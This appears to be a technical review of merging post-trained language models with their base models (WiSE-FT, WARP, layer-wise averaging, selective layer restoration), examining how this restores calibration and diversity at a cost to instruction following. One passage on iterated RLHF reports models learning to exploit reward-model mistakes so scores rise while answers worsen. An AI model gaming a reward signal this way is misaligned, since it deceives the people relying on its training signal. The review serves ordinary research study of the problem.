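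Post-training usually changes weights only slightly, so it is reasonable, as a first approximation, to treat a weight average as the same training with a stronger penalty. Liu, Guo and colleagues tried combining weights to save computing power and found that it was feasible but performed worse than combining logits.

Mixing logits and mixing weights seem to give different results when λ is raised above 1 to exaggerate the effect of post-training. Zhu and colleagues mixed logits and raised Llama-3.1-8B's Arena-Hard win rate from 24.4% at λ = 1 to 34.3% at λ = 2. Hu and colleagues mixed weights and saw instruction following collapse to about 10% at λ = 2. The comparison is only suggestive, since the models and tests differ and Zhu and colleagues had trained just one layer.

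When the earlier model is the base model, mixing also undoes part of SFT, which had no KL penalty. We can still derive a reward that would have turned the base model into the assistant in a single step, and λ scales it. But that reward includes everything SFT taught, such as answering a question at all, so λ weakens the useful parts along with the harmful ones.

### Why averaged weights work at all

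Averaging the weights of two arbitrary networks usually produces one that works poorly. Suppose one network's first hidden unit responds to animals and its second to vehicles, while the other's do the reverse. Both networks work equally well, but in the average each unit responds to a blend of animals and vehicles that the later layers can't use.

Models with a shared history mostly avoid this problem. Post-training only adjusts the base model's weights, so each unit tends to keep its role. Hu and colleagues rely on linear mode connectivity, which Frankle and colleagues described in 2020. Two sets of weights are linearly mode connected if the loss (the error that training minimizes) stays low all along the straight line between them. According to Hu and colleagues, a fine-tuned model keeps this connection to its starting point, and a merge is a point on that line.

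Hu and colleagues did not measure the loss along the line, though the good scores of their intermediate merges indirectly support connectivity. Connectivity explains why an average still works, but not why it would be better than both endpoints. Its definition also uses only one loss, while a base model and an assistant are good at different things. For averaging to beat a plain trade-off, models along the line must stay good on both measures, with calibration improving faster than instruction following declines as λ falls.

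### The feature-diversity argument

A theorem by Lin and colleagues addresses improvement directly. Their toy model is a one-layer linear classifier that adds up n features, the clues it uses to choose an answer, and picks the class that best fits the total. Each feature independently fails with probability p, and a failed feature points to a random class. Two such models share n_o features. The averaged model takes the mean of their classifier weights and the mean of their feature selections.

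Their Proposition 5.1 compares two situations. If the models were trained to recognize entirely different classes, averaging changes neither model's accuracy on its own task. If they were trained on the same classes, averaging improves accuracy by

F_p( √2 (1 − p) n / √(n + n_o) ) − F_p( (1 − p) √n )

where F_p is an increasing function that converts the strength of the evidence into accuracy. The gain is largest when the models share no features and zero when they share all of them, because different features are less likely to fail together.

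For example, take two classes, 16 features per model and p = 0.8. A failed feature is still right half the time by chance, so each feature points to the right class 60% of the time. Each model alone is right about 79% of the time. If the models share no features, the averaged model can use 32 features and is right about 88% of the time. If they share half, the formula gives 83%.

That last figure appears to be too high for weight averaging. The formula matches what happens when one adds the two models' outputs, so that a shared feature counts twice as much as the others. But in the weight average that Lin and colleagues define, a shared feature appears twice in the classifier and twice in the selection, so it counts four times as much. Redoing the calculation on that basis changes the first term to

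F_p( 2 (1 − p)(n + n_o) / √(2n + 14 n_o) )

With no shared features, accuracy is still 88%. With half of them shared, averaging gives no gain and accuracy stays at 79%. With somewhat more overlap, the average is very slightly worse than either model. An assistant starts from the earlier model's weights and probably keeps most of its features, so the toy model gives little reason to expect an improvement from averaging the two.

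The toy model also leaves out the main difficulty, which is that real merges lose some alignment. In the toy model, averaging barely reduces performance, even for unrelated tasks. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that they extend the model from classifiers to language models by analogy, treating ordinary language tasks as one classification problem and alignment as the other. The most useful idea they draw from this analogy is that averaging should help most in a network's early layers, which handle basic features that both kinds of task need, such as the meanings of words. Their experiments on separate parts of a model fit that prediction.

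### Flat minima, Bayesian averaging and the missing theorem

Hu and colleagues explain why merging restores calibration by looking at the shape of the loss around each model. A small change in the weights raises the loss a lot in a sharp minimum but very little in a flat one. They propose that instruction tuning moves a model into a sharp minimum with very confident predictions, while the base model is in a flat minimum with less certain ones. Merging moves the weights back towards the flat minimum, and earlier research has linked flatter minima to better calibration and generalization.

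Hu and colleagues also compare merging to Bayesian model averaging, which averages the predictions of many plausible sets of weights and counts the more probable sets more heavily. Where the plausible models disagree, the average is less confident, which helps correct overconfidence. They suggest that a merge approximates this with a single network.

Both ideas fit the results, but neither has been tested directly. Hu and colleagues didn't measure how sharp the minima were. The Bayesian comparison is loose because the method averages two models' weights rather than many models' predictions, and the base model isn't a plausible solution to the assistant's task. A simpler explanation that doesn't involve minima may be enough for calibration. In the drink example, halving λ lowered the model's confidence from 99% to 89%.

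Hu and colleagues found several cases in which a merged language model was more accurate than both its parent models. They note that no theorem yet explains this, and suggest looking for one in the geometry of the loss and in Bayesian averaging.

Averaging two models could give the right answer to a question that both get wrong. Suppose the base model gives options A, B and C probabilities of 50%, 10% and 40%, and the assistant gives them 10%, 50% and 40%. The base model picks A and the assistant picks B. An equal mix of their logits gives C about 47% and the others 26% each, so if C is correct, the mix is right where both parents were wrong. If A or B is correct, the mix is wrong where one parent was right. Which happens more often depends on how the two models' errors are related, and so far researchers can only find out by testing the merged model.

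## Experiments that average all the weights

Researchers tried weight averaging on image classifiers before language models, and it had almost no downside there. The results on language models are more mixed. Averaging works well on tasks that both the base model and the assistant can do, such as answering multiple-choice questions, but much less well on skills that only the assistant has, such as following detailed instructions.

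### Origins in image models

In *Robust fine-tuning of zero-shot models*, Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues (2021) worked mainly with CLIP, a model trained on images and captions from the web. CLIP can classify a picture without further training by comparing it with captions such as "a photo of a lemon". Fine-tuning CLIP on ImageNet, a standard set of labelled photographs, improves its accuracy on ImageNet but can reduce its accuracy on other data. Fine-tuning only the final layer raised ImageNet accuracy from 76.2% to 85.4%, but lowered average accuracy on five related test sets, which include sketches and sculptures of the same objects, from 73.3% to 71.8%.

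Wortsman and colleagues' remedy, WiSE-FT, takes a weighted mean of the original and fine-tuned weights. It raised accuracy on the five related datasets by 4 to 6 points over earlier methods and raised ImageNet accuracy by 1.6 points. They recommend weighting the two models equally (λ = 0.5) when there is no better information. On six further pairs of datasets, that setting improved accuracy on the unfamiliar data by 1.7 to 23.2 points and lowered it by at most 0.3 points on the data used for fine-tuning.

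These excellent results came from averaging two models that did the same job. The original CLIP could already classify ImageNet photographs fairly well, so moving the fine-tuned weights halfway back to it did little harm. Moving a post-trained language model halfway back to its base model is riskier, because the base model follows few instructions.

### Averaging the models before and after RLHF

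Lin and colleagues applied weight averaging to the alignment tax. They fine-tuned OpenLLaMA-3B, an open model with 3 billion parameters, on conversations, and then ran RLHF on a dataset about helpfulness and harmlessness. They averaged the models from before and after RLHF. At λ = 0, the result is therefore the SFT model, which already follows instructions, so averaging can't restore anything that SFT removed.

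Most of the experiments used a simple form of RLHF called rejection sampling. In each round, the model generates 32 answers to each of 2,048 prompts, a reward model selects the best answer to each, and the model trains on the selected answers. As the reward rose over ten rounds, translation and reading comprehension got steadily worse. Common-sense question answering improved at first and then declined.

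The team then compared averaging with other ways to limit the damage:

- stopping the training early, after two, four, six or eight rounds
- penalizing the model for moving its weights away from the SFT model
- low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which restricts the weight changes to a small number of directions
- distillation, which penalizes the model for giving different outputs from the SFT model
- replay, which mixes some of the original pre-training text into RLHF

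Every method reduced both the alignment tax and the reward. Averaging gave a better trade-off than nearly all the others. Replay did better than averaging on reading comprehension but worse on common sense and translation, although it used up to four times as much pre-training text as alignment data. Even that much text is only about 0.1% of OpenLLaMA's pre-training data, so the sample probably left out many abilities.

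Averaging also takes fewer training runs, because a single RLHF run is enough to produce models at every λ, while each new penalty strength needs another run.

Averaging weights also gave a clearly better trade-off than training with a KL penalty when Lin and colleagues tested penalties of 0.05, 0.1 and 0.2 with the reinforcement learning algorithm PPO. This result is more surprising, because in theory averaging should do roughly the same as training with a stronger penalty. One possible reason for the difference is that the theory assumes perfect training. Their PPO runs were unstable, and with penalties below 0.05 the models collapsed before reaching their best reward. Averaging also requires no further training.

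The main results appear as curves, so it is hard to state what share was recovered. The measure of alignment is also narrow: a reward model's score, rather than a test of whether the model follows instructions. The team repeated the experiment on Zephyr-7B, a DPO-trained assistant built on Mistral-7B, with a separate public preference model as the judge, and averaging again gave a good trade-off.

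### Which way does 0.2 point?

Lin and colleagues recommend an averaging ratio of α = 0.2, which they report reduces the tax without hurting alignment. It isn't clear which model gets the 0.2. In the printed formula, α is the RLHF model's share, which is consistent with the implementation notes, where α = 0 is the SFT model and α = 1 is the RLHF model. Read literally, the recommendation is λ = 0.2, or 80% SFT and 20% RLHF.

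It would be odd if a model with λ = 0.2 kept all its reward, since λ = 0.25 lost about half the gain in the drink example. The advice makes more sense if 0.2 is the SFT model's share, which would make λ = 0.8. A layer-wise version of the method, also set to 0.2, slightly raised Zephyr's win rate in a comparison judged by GPT-4, which is also easier to explain if the merge was mostly Zephyr. This reading is an inference, because the appendix on this setting repeats that it doesn't reduce alignment but doesn't specify which model the 0.2 refers to. Anyone using the advice should test both ends of the range.

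### WARP: averaging during RLHF

In *WARP*, Ramé, Ferret and colleagues (2024) made weight averaging part of training. They started from an SFT version of Gemma 7B and averaged weights at three points in each round.

The first average changes the reference model in the KL penalty. Instead of a fixed SFT model, WARP uses a moving average of the current model's own past weights, called the anchor:

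anchor ← 0.99 × anchor + 0.01 × current model

The anchor starts at the SFT model and slowly follows the model being trained, so the penalty is strict at first and looser later. If the model stopped changing, the anchor would close half the distance to it in about 69 steps. With a fixed anchor and β = 0.1, the reward stopped rising at about −0.62 on an arbitrary scale. Lowering β to 0.01 raised that limit to −0.46, and the moving anchor allowed training to go further.

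The second average combines separate training runs. WARP usually trains two models from the same start, showing them the prompts in a different order, and then merges them along an arc:

merged = start + [sin((1 − t)Ω) / sin Ω] · δ₁ + [sin(tΩ) / sin Ω] · δ₂

Here δ₁ and δ₂ are the changes the two runs made to the starting weights, Ω is the angle between them, and t is the second run's share, normally one half. Ramé and colleagues found that Ω was close to 90°, so the runs had changed the weights in almost unrelated directions. At 90°, if each change has length 1, a plain average takes half of each and the combined change has length 0.71, which leaves the merged model closer to the starting weights than either run. The arc takes 0.71 of each, which keeps the length at 1. In the experiments, the arc gave higher rewards than the plain average, with slightly more drift from the SFT model.

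The third average, the one that resembles WiSE-FT, moves the merged model back towards the starting point along a straight line, typically to λ = 0.3. This reduces drift, measured by KL divergence, proportionally more than it reduces reward. The resulting models had higher rewards than the original training runs at the same drift.

WARP then repeats the procedure, starting the next two runs from the λ = 0.3 model. Each round moves the starting point a little further from the SFT model.

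Ramé and colleagues compared the finished models' answers with those of Mixtral 8x7B, on a scale where 0 is a tie and 0.5 means slightly better than Mixtral. Reinforcement learning with the moving anchor alone scored 0.07. WARP scored 0.13 after one round, 0.18 after three and 0.17 after five, so the gains had stopped by the fifth round. The third-round model beat Google's own assistant, Gemma 7B 1.1, on every benchmark tested, including the school mathematics problems of GSM8K, where it scored 66.8% against Gemma's 55.6%.

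That is good evidence that WARP produces a strong assistant, but weaker evidence that it recovers base-model properties. Gemma 1.1 is a different assistant, not WARP's starting point, so the comparison doesn't show how much of any loss WARP undid. KL divergence measures forgetting only indirectly. The method also takes a lot of compute. Five rounds of two runs took 66,000 training steps in total, about seven times as many as one ordinary run of 9,000.

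### Can interpolation rescue a bad run?

Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) later tested WARP's third step separately in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*. They studied what happens when developers repeat RLHF several times, collecting new preferences and training a new reward model each time. The language model can learn to exploit mistakes in the reward model, so that its score rises while its answers get worse. To detect this, they used a much larger reward model as a stand-in for human judges.

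The experiments compared starting each new round from the SFT model, from the latest model, and, as WARP does, from an interpolation between the latest model and its own starting point.

Restarting from the SFT model was the most reliable method. Continuing from the latest model was the worst, because once it had learned to exploit the reward model it could not recover. Interpolation improved steadily with each round but did not overtake restarting within four rounds. It also did not fix the worst runs, which is unsurprising because a model at λ = 0.3 keeps 30% of the last round's weight changes.

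The two studies don't really contradict each other. Wolf and colleagues used a model with only 410 million parameters and a KL penalty a thousandth as strong as WARP's, so their models were freer to drift. They also didn't use a moving anchor or merge separate runs. Interpolation did better with a larger reward model, and they suggest it might catch up with a fresh start after more rounds. For now, interpolation seems to work well for moderating a successful training run but poorly for repairing a failed one.

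### Merging released assistants with their base models

None of these studies used a raw base language model or measured calibration, but Hu and colleagues did both. They merged pairs of released base and assistant models from the Gemma-3, Qwen2.5 and Llama-3.1 families, using nine values of λ from 0.1 to 0.9 for each pair. Merging does not require a graphics processor. They report full results for seven pairs on three multiple-choice tests (MMLU-Pro, GPQA and BIG-Bench Hard), IFEval for instruction following, and the hardest MATH problems.

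Besides linear merging (along a straight line) and spherical merging (along an arc), Hu and colleagues tried DARE-TIES, which first deletes a random subset of the changes made by post-training and scales up the rest to compensate. In the first version of the paper, they kept 90% of the changes.

The choice of method made little difference on the multiple-choice tests. For Gemma-3-12B at λ = 0.5, the three methods scored between 43.3% and 44.1% on MMLU-Pro, with an ECE between 0.265 and 0.282. For Qwen2.5-3B at λ = 0.5, linear and spherical merging gave identical scores on every test, probably because a base model and its assistant have such similar weights. Ramé and colleagues found that the changes from separate training runs point in different directions, but the full sets of weights are almost parallel. When two sets of weights are nearly parallel, the arc that spherical merging follows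 between them is hardly different from the straight line that linear merging follows.

Another reason DARE-TIES adds little here is that its second half resolves conflicts between fine-tuned models that change a weight in opposite directions, and there is only one fine-tuned model.

### Accuracy above both parents

Many merges were more accurate than both of the models they came from. Hu and colleagues emphasize gains of more than 4 points over the assistant on MMLU-Pro for the two largest Gemma models. In both cases, the base model scored higher than the assistant, and the best spherical merge beat the base model by 1.9 points for Gemma-3-12B and 2.5 points for Gemma-3-27B.

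Gains for the other models varied a lot. Qwen2.5-3B gained 5.0 points over its better parent and Qwen2.5-7B gained 2.3, but the smallest Gemma and Qwen models in the table gained less than 1 point. Llama-3.1-8B only matched its assistant.

Picking the best of nine merges by their scores on a test exaggerates the gain on that test a little, because some of the winner's lead will be luck. Such luck can't explain the result for Gemma-3-27B on MMLU-Pro, where all nine spherical merges beat both parents. On BIG-Bench Hard, however, the best of them beat the assistant by only 0.4 points, so the improvement shouldn't be expected on every test.

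### What Gemma-3-27B gains and loses

The effect on calibration is larger, and it comes with a greater loss of instruction following. The table shows spherical merges of Gemma-3-27B, moving from the assistant back to the base model. "ECE recovered" is the share of calibration recovered on MMLU-Pro. "IFEval lost" is the share of post-training's gain in instruction following that the merge removes.

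| λ | MMLU-Pro accuracy | MMLU-Pro ECE | ECE recovered | IFEval | IFEval lost | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (assistant) | 47.8% | 0.478 | 0% | 80.6% | 0% | 63.1% |
| 0.9 | 49.8% | 0.341 | 31% | 77.6% | 5% | 63.1% |
| 0.8 | 50.6% | 0.312 | 38% | 75.6% | 8% | 62.2% |
| 0.7 | 51.0% | 0.284 | 44% | 64.0% | 28% | 58.6% |
| 0.5 | 51.9% | 0.219 | 59% | 51.9% | 48% | 52.6% |
| 0.3 | 51.4% | 0.156 | 73% | 40.7% | 66% | 43.8% |
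| 0.1 | 50.4% | 0.077 | 91% | 22.9% | 96% | 33.1% |
| 0 (base) | 49.4% | 0.037 | 100% | 20.3% | 100% | 24.9% |

The first step away from the assistant, to λ = 0.9, gives by far the best trade-off. The merge recovers 31% of the lost calibration, loses 5% of the gain in instruction following, and is as good at mathematics as the assistant. Moving from 0.8 to 0.5 recovers another 21 points of calibration but loses another 40 points of instruction following. Calibration recovers by similar amounts on the other multiple-choice tests, with 26% on GPQA and 28% on BIG-Bench Hard at λ = 0.9, and 62% and 67% at λ = 0.5.

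The merge at λ = 0.9 is better calibrated than the assistant, but its ECE of 0.341 is still too high for users to rely on its confidence.

### Is λ = 0.5 good advice?

Hu and colleagues suggest λ = 0.5 as a simple default that works well across benchmarks. At that setting, the averaged Gemma-3-27B model follows 52% of IFEval's instructions, compared with 81% for the assistant, a drop that few people who want an assistant would accept.

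The advice is based on multiple-choice accuracy and doesn't take IFEval or MATH into account. On MMLU-Pro, the three Gemma models in the full results do best at λ = 0.4 or 0.5, and accuracy barely changes around that point. Even on MMLU-Pro, the advice doesn't hold for the other families, since the best spherical merges of the Qwen models are at λ = 0.7 to 0.9.

The next table compares λ = 0.5 with λ = 0.9 for all seven pairs, again with spherical merging. For each setting, the last two columns give the share of the gain from post-training that the merge loses.

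| Model | λ = 0.5: ECE recovered | IFEval lost | MATH lost | λ = 0.9: ECE recovered | IFEval lost | MATH lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | 60% | 71% | 53% | 19% | 19% | 3% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 53% | 51% | 32% | 20% | 2% | 2% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 59% | 48% | 27% | 31% | 5% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 79% | 89% | 87% | 57% | 79% | 89% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 82% | 50% | 79% | 48% | 26% | 57% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 78% | 48% | 77% | 45% | 35% | 50% |
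| Llama-3.1-8B | 108% | 76% | 60% | 96% | 52% | 33% |

At λ = 0.5, every model loses about half or more of its gain in instruction following, and the losses in mathematics range from 27% to 87%. With CLIP, the midpoint lost almost nothing. The results probably differ because a base model can answer multiple-choice questions but can't follow the instructions in IFEval.

The midpoint isn't an obvious choice for multiple-choice questions either. On MMLU-Pro, Gemma-3-27B's base model is only 2.5 points less accurate than the λ = 0.5 merge, and its ECE is 0.037, compared with 0.219 for the merge. Someone who only needs calibrated answers to such questions could use the base model with a few worked examples.

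For the two larger Gemma models, λ = 0.9 is a much better default, and 0.8 may be as good for the 27B model. The 27B model's linear merge at λ = 0.8 scores 77.6% on IFEval, the same as its spherical merge at 0.9, and recovers 37% of the ECE gap. For the Qwen and Llama models, even λ = 0.9 causes a large loss in performance, so no single value of λ suits all seven models.

Hu and colleagues describe their best merges as Pareto-superior, meaning better than the assistant on one measure and no worse on the other. This is correct for accuracy and calibration on the same multiple-choice test, but not when instruction following is included. None of the merges in their full results, with any method or any λ from 0.1 to 0.9, matched its assistant on IFEval.

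### Diversity and predicting people's answers

There is less evidence on diversity. Hu and colleagues tested merges of Gemma-3-12B on part of NoveltyBench, a set of open-ended prompts. The benchmark has two measures: the number of different ideas a model produces, and a utility score that combines novelty with quality.

The assistant repeated itself, while the base model's answers were varied but unfocused. Merges between them had high utility and gave more varied answers than the assistant. The paper plots these results without listing the scores, so readers can't calculate the recovered share or compare it properly with the loss on IFEval. The experiment also tested only one model on a selected set of prompts. The direction of the result is believable because it matches what happened to confidence, but its size is uncertain.

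SimBench uses 20 datasets from the social and behavioral sciences to test how well a model predicts the way a group of people would divide between the possible answers. A model that puts nearly all its probability on one answer should do badly, because people usually disagree. The best merge scored 20.4, compared with 18.2 for the assistant and 7.7 for the base model.

The merged model is much better than the base model but only 2.2 points better than the assistant, though Hu and colleagues call this a substantial improvement on both. It also isn't recovery in the usual sense, because post-training had raised the score above the base model's. The merge plausibly keeps the assistant's ability to understand the task while spreading its probabilities more widely.

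### The jump between 0.9 and 1

In the full results, scores usually change gradually from one λ to the next, but many jump between 0.9 and 1, which makes all of these figures harder to interpret.

| Model and measure | λ = 0.8 | λ = 0.9 | λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, IFEval | 32.5% | 39.2% | 73.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, MMLU-Pro ECE | 0.059 | 0.064 | 0.191 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, MATH | 35.5% | 35.8% | 49.0% |
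| Qwen2.5-7B, MMLU-Pro ECE | 0.231 | 0.277 | 0.451 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, MMLU-Pro accuracy | 37.7% | 37.8% | 32.8% |
| Gemma-3-27B, MMLU-Pro ECE | 0.312 | 0.341 | 0.478 |
| Gemma-3-12B, IFEval | 67.1% | 76.2% | 77.1% |

Llama is the extreme case. Its ECE is 0.059 in the base model and 0.064 at λ = 0.9, so almost all the loss of calibration happens between λ = 0.9 and λ = 1. About half of the gain in instruction following also happens in that range, and the merged models' toxicity scores jump there too, but Gemma-3-12B's IFEval score hardly changes.

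The jump could be real. A small change in the weights can determine whether a model ends its answer at the right point or uses the required format. That might explain a jump in IFEval or MATH, where the model has to write out an answer. It is less plausible for ECE, which is computed from the probabilities of multiple-choice options and should change more smoothly.

The released assistants and the merged models may also have run under different conditions. The chat template is an obvious candidate because it affects both instruction following and confidence. Hu and colleagues followed the standard settings of a public leaderboard for their prompts, but they don't report whether they used a chat template or which tokenizer (the component that splits text into tokens) the merged models had. They built the merges with Arcee AI's *mergekit*, where the tokenizer and the chat template are separate,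 optional settings, so a merged model could have ended up with different ones from the released assistant. Nothing in the paper confirms that this happened.

Some of the other results suggest that something besides the weights was changing. Qwen2.5-7B's IFEval score rises fairly steadily with λ under spherical merging, but under linear merging it goes from 43% at λ = 0.3 to 27% at 0.4, 50% at 0.5 and 33% at 0.6. The two methods produce almost the same model and their scores are close on every other test, so the gap of about 20 points on IFEval at λ = 0.6 is hard to attribute to the weights.

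An overconfident model's average confidence is roughly its accuracy plus its ECE. By this estimate, Gemma-3-12B's average confidence on MMLU-Pro is about 82% at λ = 0.8, 84% at 0.9, and 93% at both 1 and 1.1. The jump between 0.9 and 1, with little change on either side, looks more like two groups of runs under different conditions than one smooth curve.

But it also counts against the simplest version of the template explanation. The model at λ = 1.1 was also produced by merging, yet it behaves like the released assistant, so the explanation works only if the runs above 1 had different settings from the runs below 1. The size of the jump is also a problem, because Llama's ECE rises by 0.127, whereas adding a chat template raised ECE by only 0.027 on average in the earlier comparison of six model pairs.

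Whether different conditions caused the jump matters most for λ = 0.9, which seemed to offer the best trade-off. Between λ = 0.5 and 0.9, Gemma-3-27B's ECE rises by about 0.03 at each step. At that rate, it would have reached about 0.37 at λ = 1, not 0.478. Measured from 0.37, the merge at λ = 0.9 would recover only about 9% of the gap instead of 31%, and the one at λ = 0.5 about 45% instead of 59%. If different conditions did cause the jump, the loss of instruction following may also be overstated, because the Llama and Qwen merges might do much better with the right settings.

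Researchers could settle most of this by passing the released assistant through the same merging software at λ = 1, which should leave its weights unchanged, and testing the result exactly as they tested the other merges. If the scores matched those of the released assistant, the jump would be a property of the weights, and a few more merges between 0.9 and 1 would show where it happens.

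## Experiments that restore only some layers

Averaging all of a language model's weights by the same amount treats every layer alike, but post-training may improve some layers and damage others. If so, restoring only the damaged layers should recover the lost properties with less loss of alignment. For diversity, restoring a well-chosen block of layers does work better than averaging the whole model, though the evidence that the diversity collapse occurs in that block is much weaker. The effect on calibration is unknown because these experiments measured only reward, accuracy, quality and diversity.

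### A separate coefficient for each part

Lin and colleagues divided the 26 layers of OpenLLaMA-3B into an input part (layers 1–8), a middle part (9–17) and an output part (18–26). They first averaged the RLHF model's weights with the SFT model's in one part at a time, leaving the other two parts unchanged. As their theory predicted, averaging only the input part raised both the reward and the scores on language tasks, whether the RLHF model had been trained with rejection sampling, PPO or DPO.

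Their method, Heterogeneous Model Averaging (HMA), gives each part its own merge coefficient:

maximize E[r(x, y)] subject to (λ₁ + λ₂ + λ₃) / 3 = λ

Here y is an answer from the merged model. The constraint is meant to limit forgetting. Nobody can test every ability a model might lose, so Lin and colleagues assume that merges with the same average coefficient forget about equally, and look for the one with the highest reward.

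Choosing the three coefficients with reinforcement learning would be cumbersome, so the researchers start from answers that the RLHF model writes to the training prompts. They sample about 2,000 of the 5,000 answers with the highest rewards, then search for the coefficients that make the sampled answers most probable. Because the RLHF model wrote these answers, an unconstrained search would presumably drift towards λ = 1 everywhere. The constraint forces the search to apply a limited amount of RLHF where it matters most.

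The formula that enforces the constraint seems to contain an error. As printed, it makes the three coefficients sum to λ rather than average λ, so a target of 0.2 would give an average of about 0.07. It is unclear whether the experiments used the printed formula.

HMA gave a better trade-off than a single coefficient with all three RLHF methods. Increasing the number of parts to six or nine raised the reward further but lowered reading comprehension, although the results were still better than plain averaging. Lin and colleagues attribute the drop to overfitting. Each extra coefficient gives the search another way to raise the reward, and the search does not measure language ability. They saw a similar problem when they used AdaMerging, an earlier method, to tune all 26 layers on reading comprehension. The merged model did well on that task but poorly on common-sense questions.

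HMA was also applied to two 7-billion-parameter assistants. Each assistant's win rate is the share of prompts on which GPT-4 preferred the assistant's answer to GPT-4's own.

| Model | Win rate | Reading | Common sense | Translation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B-β | 8.10% | 37.47 | 66.34 | 36.55 |
| with HMA | 9.32% | 38.93 | 66.55 | 37.23 |
| Zephyr-7B-Gemma | 11.3% | 41.15 | 66.3 | 38.09 |
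| with HMA | 11.5% | 42.45 | 66.4 | 38.71 |

Every score rose slightly. The benchmark, AlpacaEval 2.0, has 805 prompts, so the larger gain in win rate amounts to about ten more wins. Lin and colleagues had a limited budget for GPT-4 and left plain averaging out of this comparison, so it's unclear whether the separate coefficients caused the gains.

### Choosing a block with random digits and letters

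*Not All Layers Need Tuning* (Zhang, Wang and Soh, 2026) introduces Selective Layer Restoration, which replaces one unbroken block of an assistant's layers with the base model's. In effect, λ is 0 inside the block and 1 everywhere else. Like averaging, this needs no training and no extra computation when the model runs.

A model with 32 layers has about 500 possible blocks, and judging hundreds of stories from each would be expensive. Zhang, Wang and Soh instead score the blocks on a simple proxy task, Constrained Random Character, whose 40 prompts ask for a random digit or letter within a range, such as an integer from 0 to 5. Each valid answer is a single token, so the researchers can read its probability from the model without sampling.

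For a prompt x with a set of valid answers V(x), the quality score is the total probability of a valid answer:

Q(x) = Σ p(v | x), summed over v in V(x)

The diversity score is the entropy of the valid answers, after rescaling their probabilities to add up to 1:

D(x) = −Σ p̃(v | x) log p̃(v | x), where p̃(v | x) = p(v | x) / Q(x)

Suppose a model asked for an integer from 0 to 5 gives 3 a probability of 90% and each of the other five digits 1%. The remaining 5% goes to invalid answers, so its quality is 0.95, but its diversity is only 0.29. A model that spread the same 95% evenly over the six digits would have a diversity of log 6, or 1.79.

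The selection rule discards any block that lowers average quality below 90% of the assistant's, then picks the remaining block with the highest average diversity. The search took 30 minutes to an hour per model on one GPU. Counting layers from 0, it chose layers 12–17 of 32 in Llama-3.1-8B, 12–27 of 28 in Qwen2.5-7B, and 17–27 of 42 in Gemma-2-9B.

None of the three assistants was on the Pareto front for the proxy task, so for each of them, restoring some block of layers improved diversity or validity without harming the other. Extending the restored block from a fixed starting layer generally raised diversity and gradually lowered validity.

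### Creative writing

Picking random digits is very different from writing stories, so Zhang, Wang and Soh also tested the chosen blocks on creative writing. They sampled 32 poems, stories or jokes for each of 300 prompts, measured diversity by embedding distance, and had Gemini 2.5 Pro judge quality. On average, restoring a block raised diversity by 42.5% and lowered quality by 2.1%. Whole-model averaging, tuned on the same proxy task, raised diversity by 27.3% and lowered quality by 6.0%.

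The detailed scores reproduce the figures for block restoration but not for averaging, where they give about +24% and −7%. Part of the mismatch looks like a copying error. The entry for Gemma's jokes under averaging is identical to the one for Qwen's jokes under block restoration, including the standard deviation. Qwen's average diversity scores for stories are also identical to those for its poems.

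None of this changes the ranking. If anything, the mean gains overstate the benefit of whole-model averaging, because much of its gain comes from a 132% rise in the diversity of Qwen's jokes. Excluding Qwen's jokes, whole-model averaging gained roughly 10–14% and block restoration gained 35%.

The study doesn't report the base models' scores, so readers can't calculate what share of the lost diversity was recovered. The Olmo 3 assistants kept about 36% of their base model's diversity. As a very rough estimate, raising that by 42.5% would bring it to 51%, closing about a quarter of the gap with the base model.

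### Open questions and a comparison with cheaper methods

The gains were larger on CoverageQA, a set of 40 questions that each have many correct answers. When Zhang, Wang and Soh asked for a US national park, the sample answers from the original Llama assistant were all Yellowstone. After restoration, the model also named Acadia, the Everglades, Glacier and several others. Across the three models, the share of correct answers that appeared at least once in 128 samples rose by 169.5%, while precision (the share of samples that were correct) fell by 1.8%.

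The table gives that coverage for each model. It also includes two methods that don't change the weights: a higher sampling temperature, and verbalized sampling, which prompts the model for several answers with probabilities.

| Method | Llama | Qwen | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant | 20% | 9% | 10% |
| Whole-model averaging | 29% | 12% | 12% |
| Restored block | 46% | 23% | 31% |
| Assistant, temperature 1.5 | 33% | 12% | 17% |
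| Assistant, verbalized sampling | 37% | 25% | 19% |
| Restored block, temperature 1.5 | 62% | 41% | 51% |
| Restored block, verbalized sampling | 64% | 32% | 36% |

Restoring a block of layers worked better than either simpler method for Llama and Gemma, but the prompt alone worked slightly better for Qwen. Combining restoration with a higher temperature at least tripled every assistant's original coverage, and precision stayed at 95% or higher.

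For creative writing, raising the temperature is a stronger alternative to restoration. With Qwen's doubtful story scores excluded, raising it from 1 to 1.5 made the original assistants about 25% more diverse and increased the judge's scores by about 3%. The high temperature did little harm because these runs used min-p sampling, which discards tokens much less likely than the top one. A higher temperature is probably the first thing to try for more varied stories, but restoration adds further diversity. At temperature 1.5, the restored models were 42% more diverse than the assistants, with almost no loss of quality.

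### Mathematics problems that the assistant got wrong

The restored models also did much better on school mathematics problems from GSM8K. Gemma's pass@1 rose from 1% to 21% and its pass@64 from 26% to 84%. Llama's pass@64 rose from 66% to 95% and Qwen's from 73% to 91%. Whole-model averaging reached 44% for Gemma, 80% for Llama and 77% for Qwen.

Zhang, Wang and Soh tested each model on 100 problems that the assistant had got wrong when it always picked the most likely token. Almost any competent model that behaves differently will beat the assistant on such a set, because the set leaves out every problem the assistant had solved. The restored models may now fail some of those problems. The selection may also favor block restoration over averaging, because an average that stays close to the assistant will repeat more of its mistakes. The results show that restoration helps a model find solutions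 it had been missing, but not that it improves mathematics overall.

### How much of the baseline was the base model?

Zhang, Wang and Soh define their averaging coefficient as the base model's share and report values of 0.85 for Llama, 0.50 for Qwen and 0.90 for Gemma. By this definition, the averaged Gemma would be 90% base model, or λ = 0.1. This is hard to believe because the averaged Gemma answered open questions with 99.3% precision and lost only about 4% of its writing quality, whereas a merge of the larger Gemma-3-27B at λ = 0.1 lost 96% of its gain in instruction following.

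The values make more sense as the assistant's share, which would make λ 0.85, 0.50 and 0.90. Under that reading, Qwen's average contains the most base model, and it did lose the most quality, 20% on poems and 15% on stories. The comparison between the methods holds under either reading, but anyone copying the baseline should check which model the values refer to.

### Did the position of the block matter?

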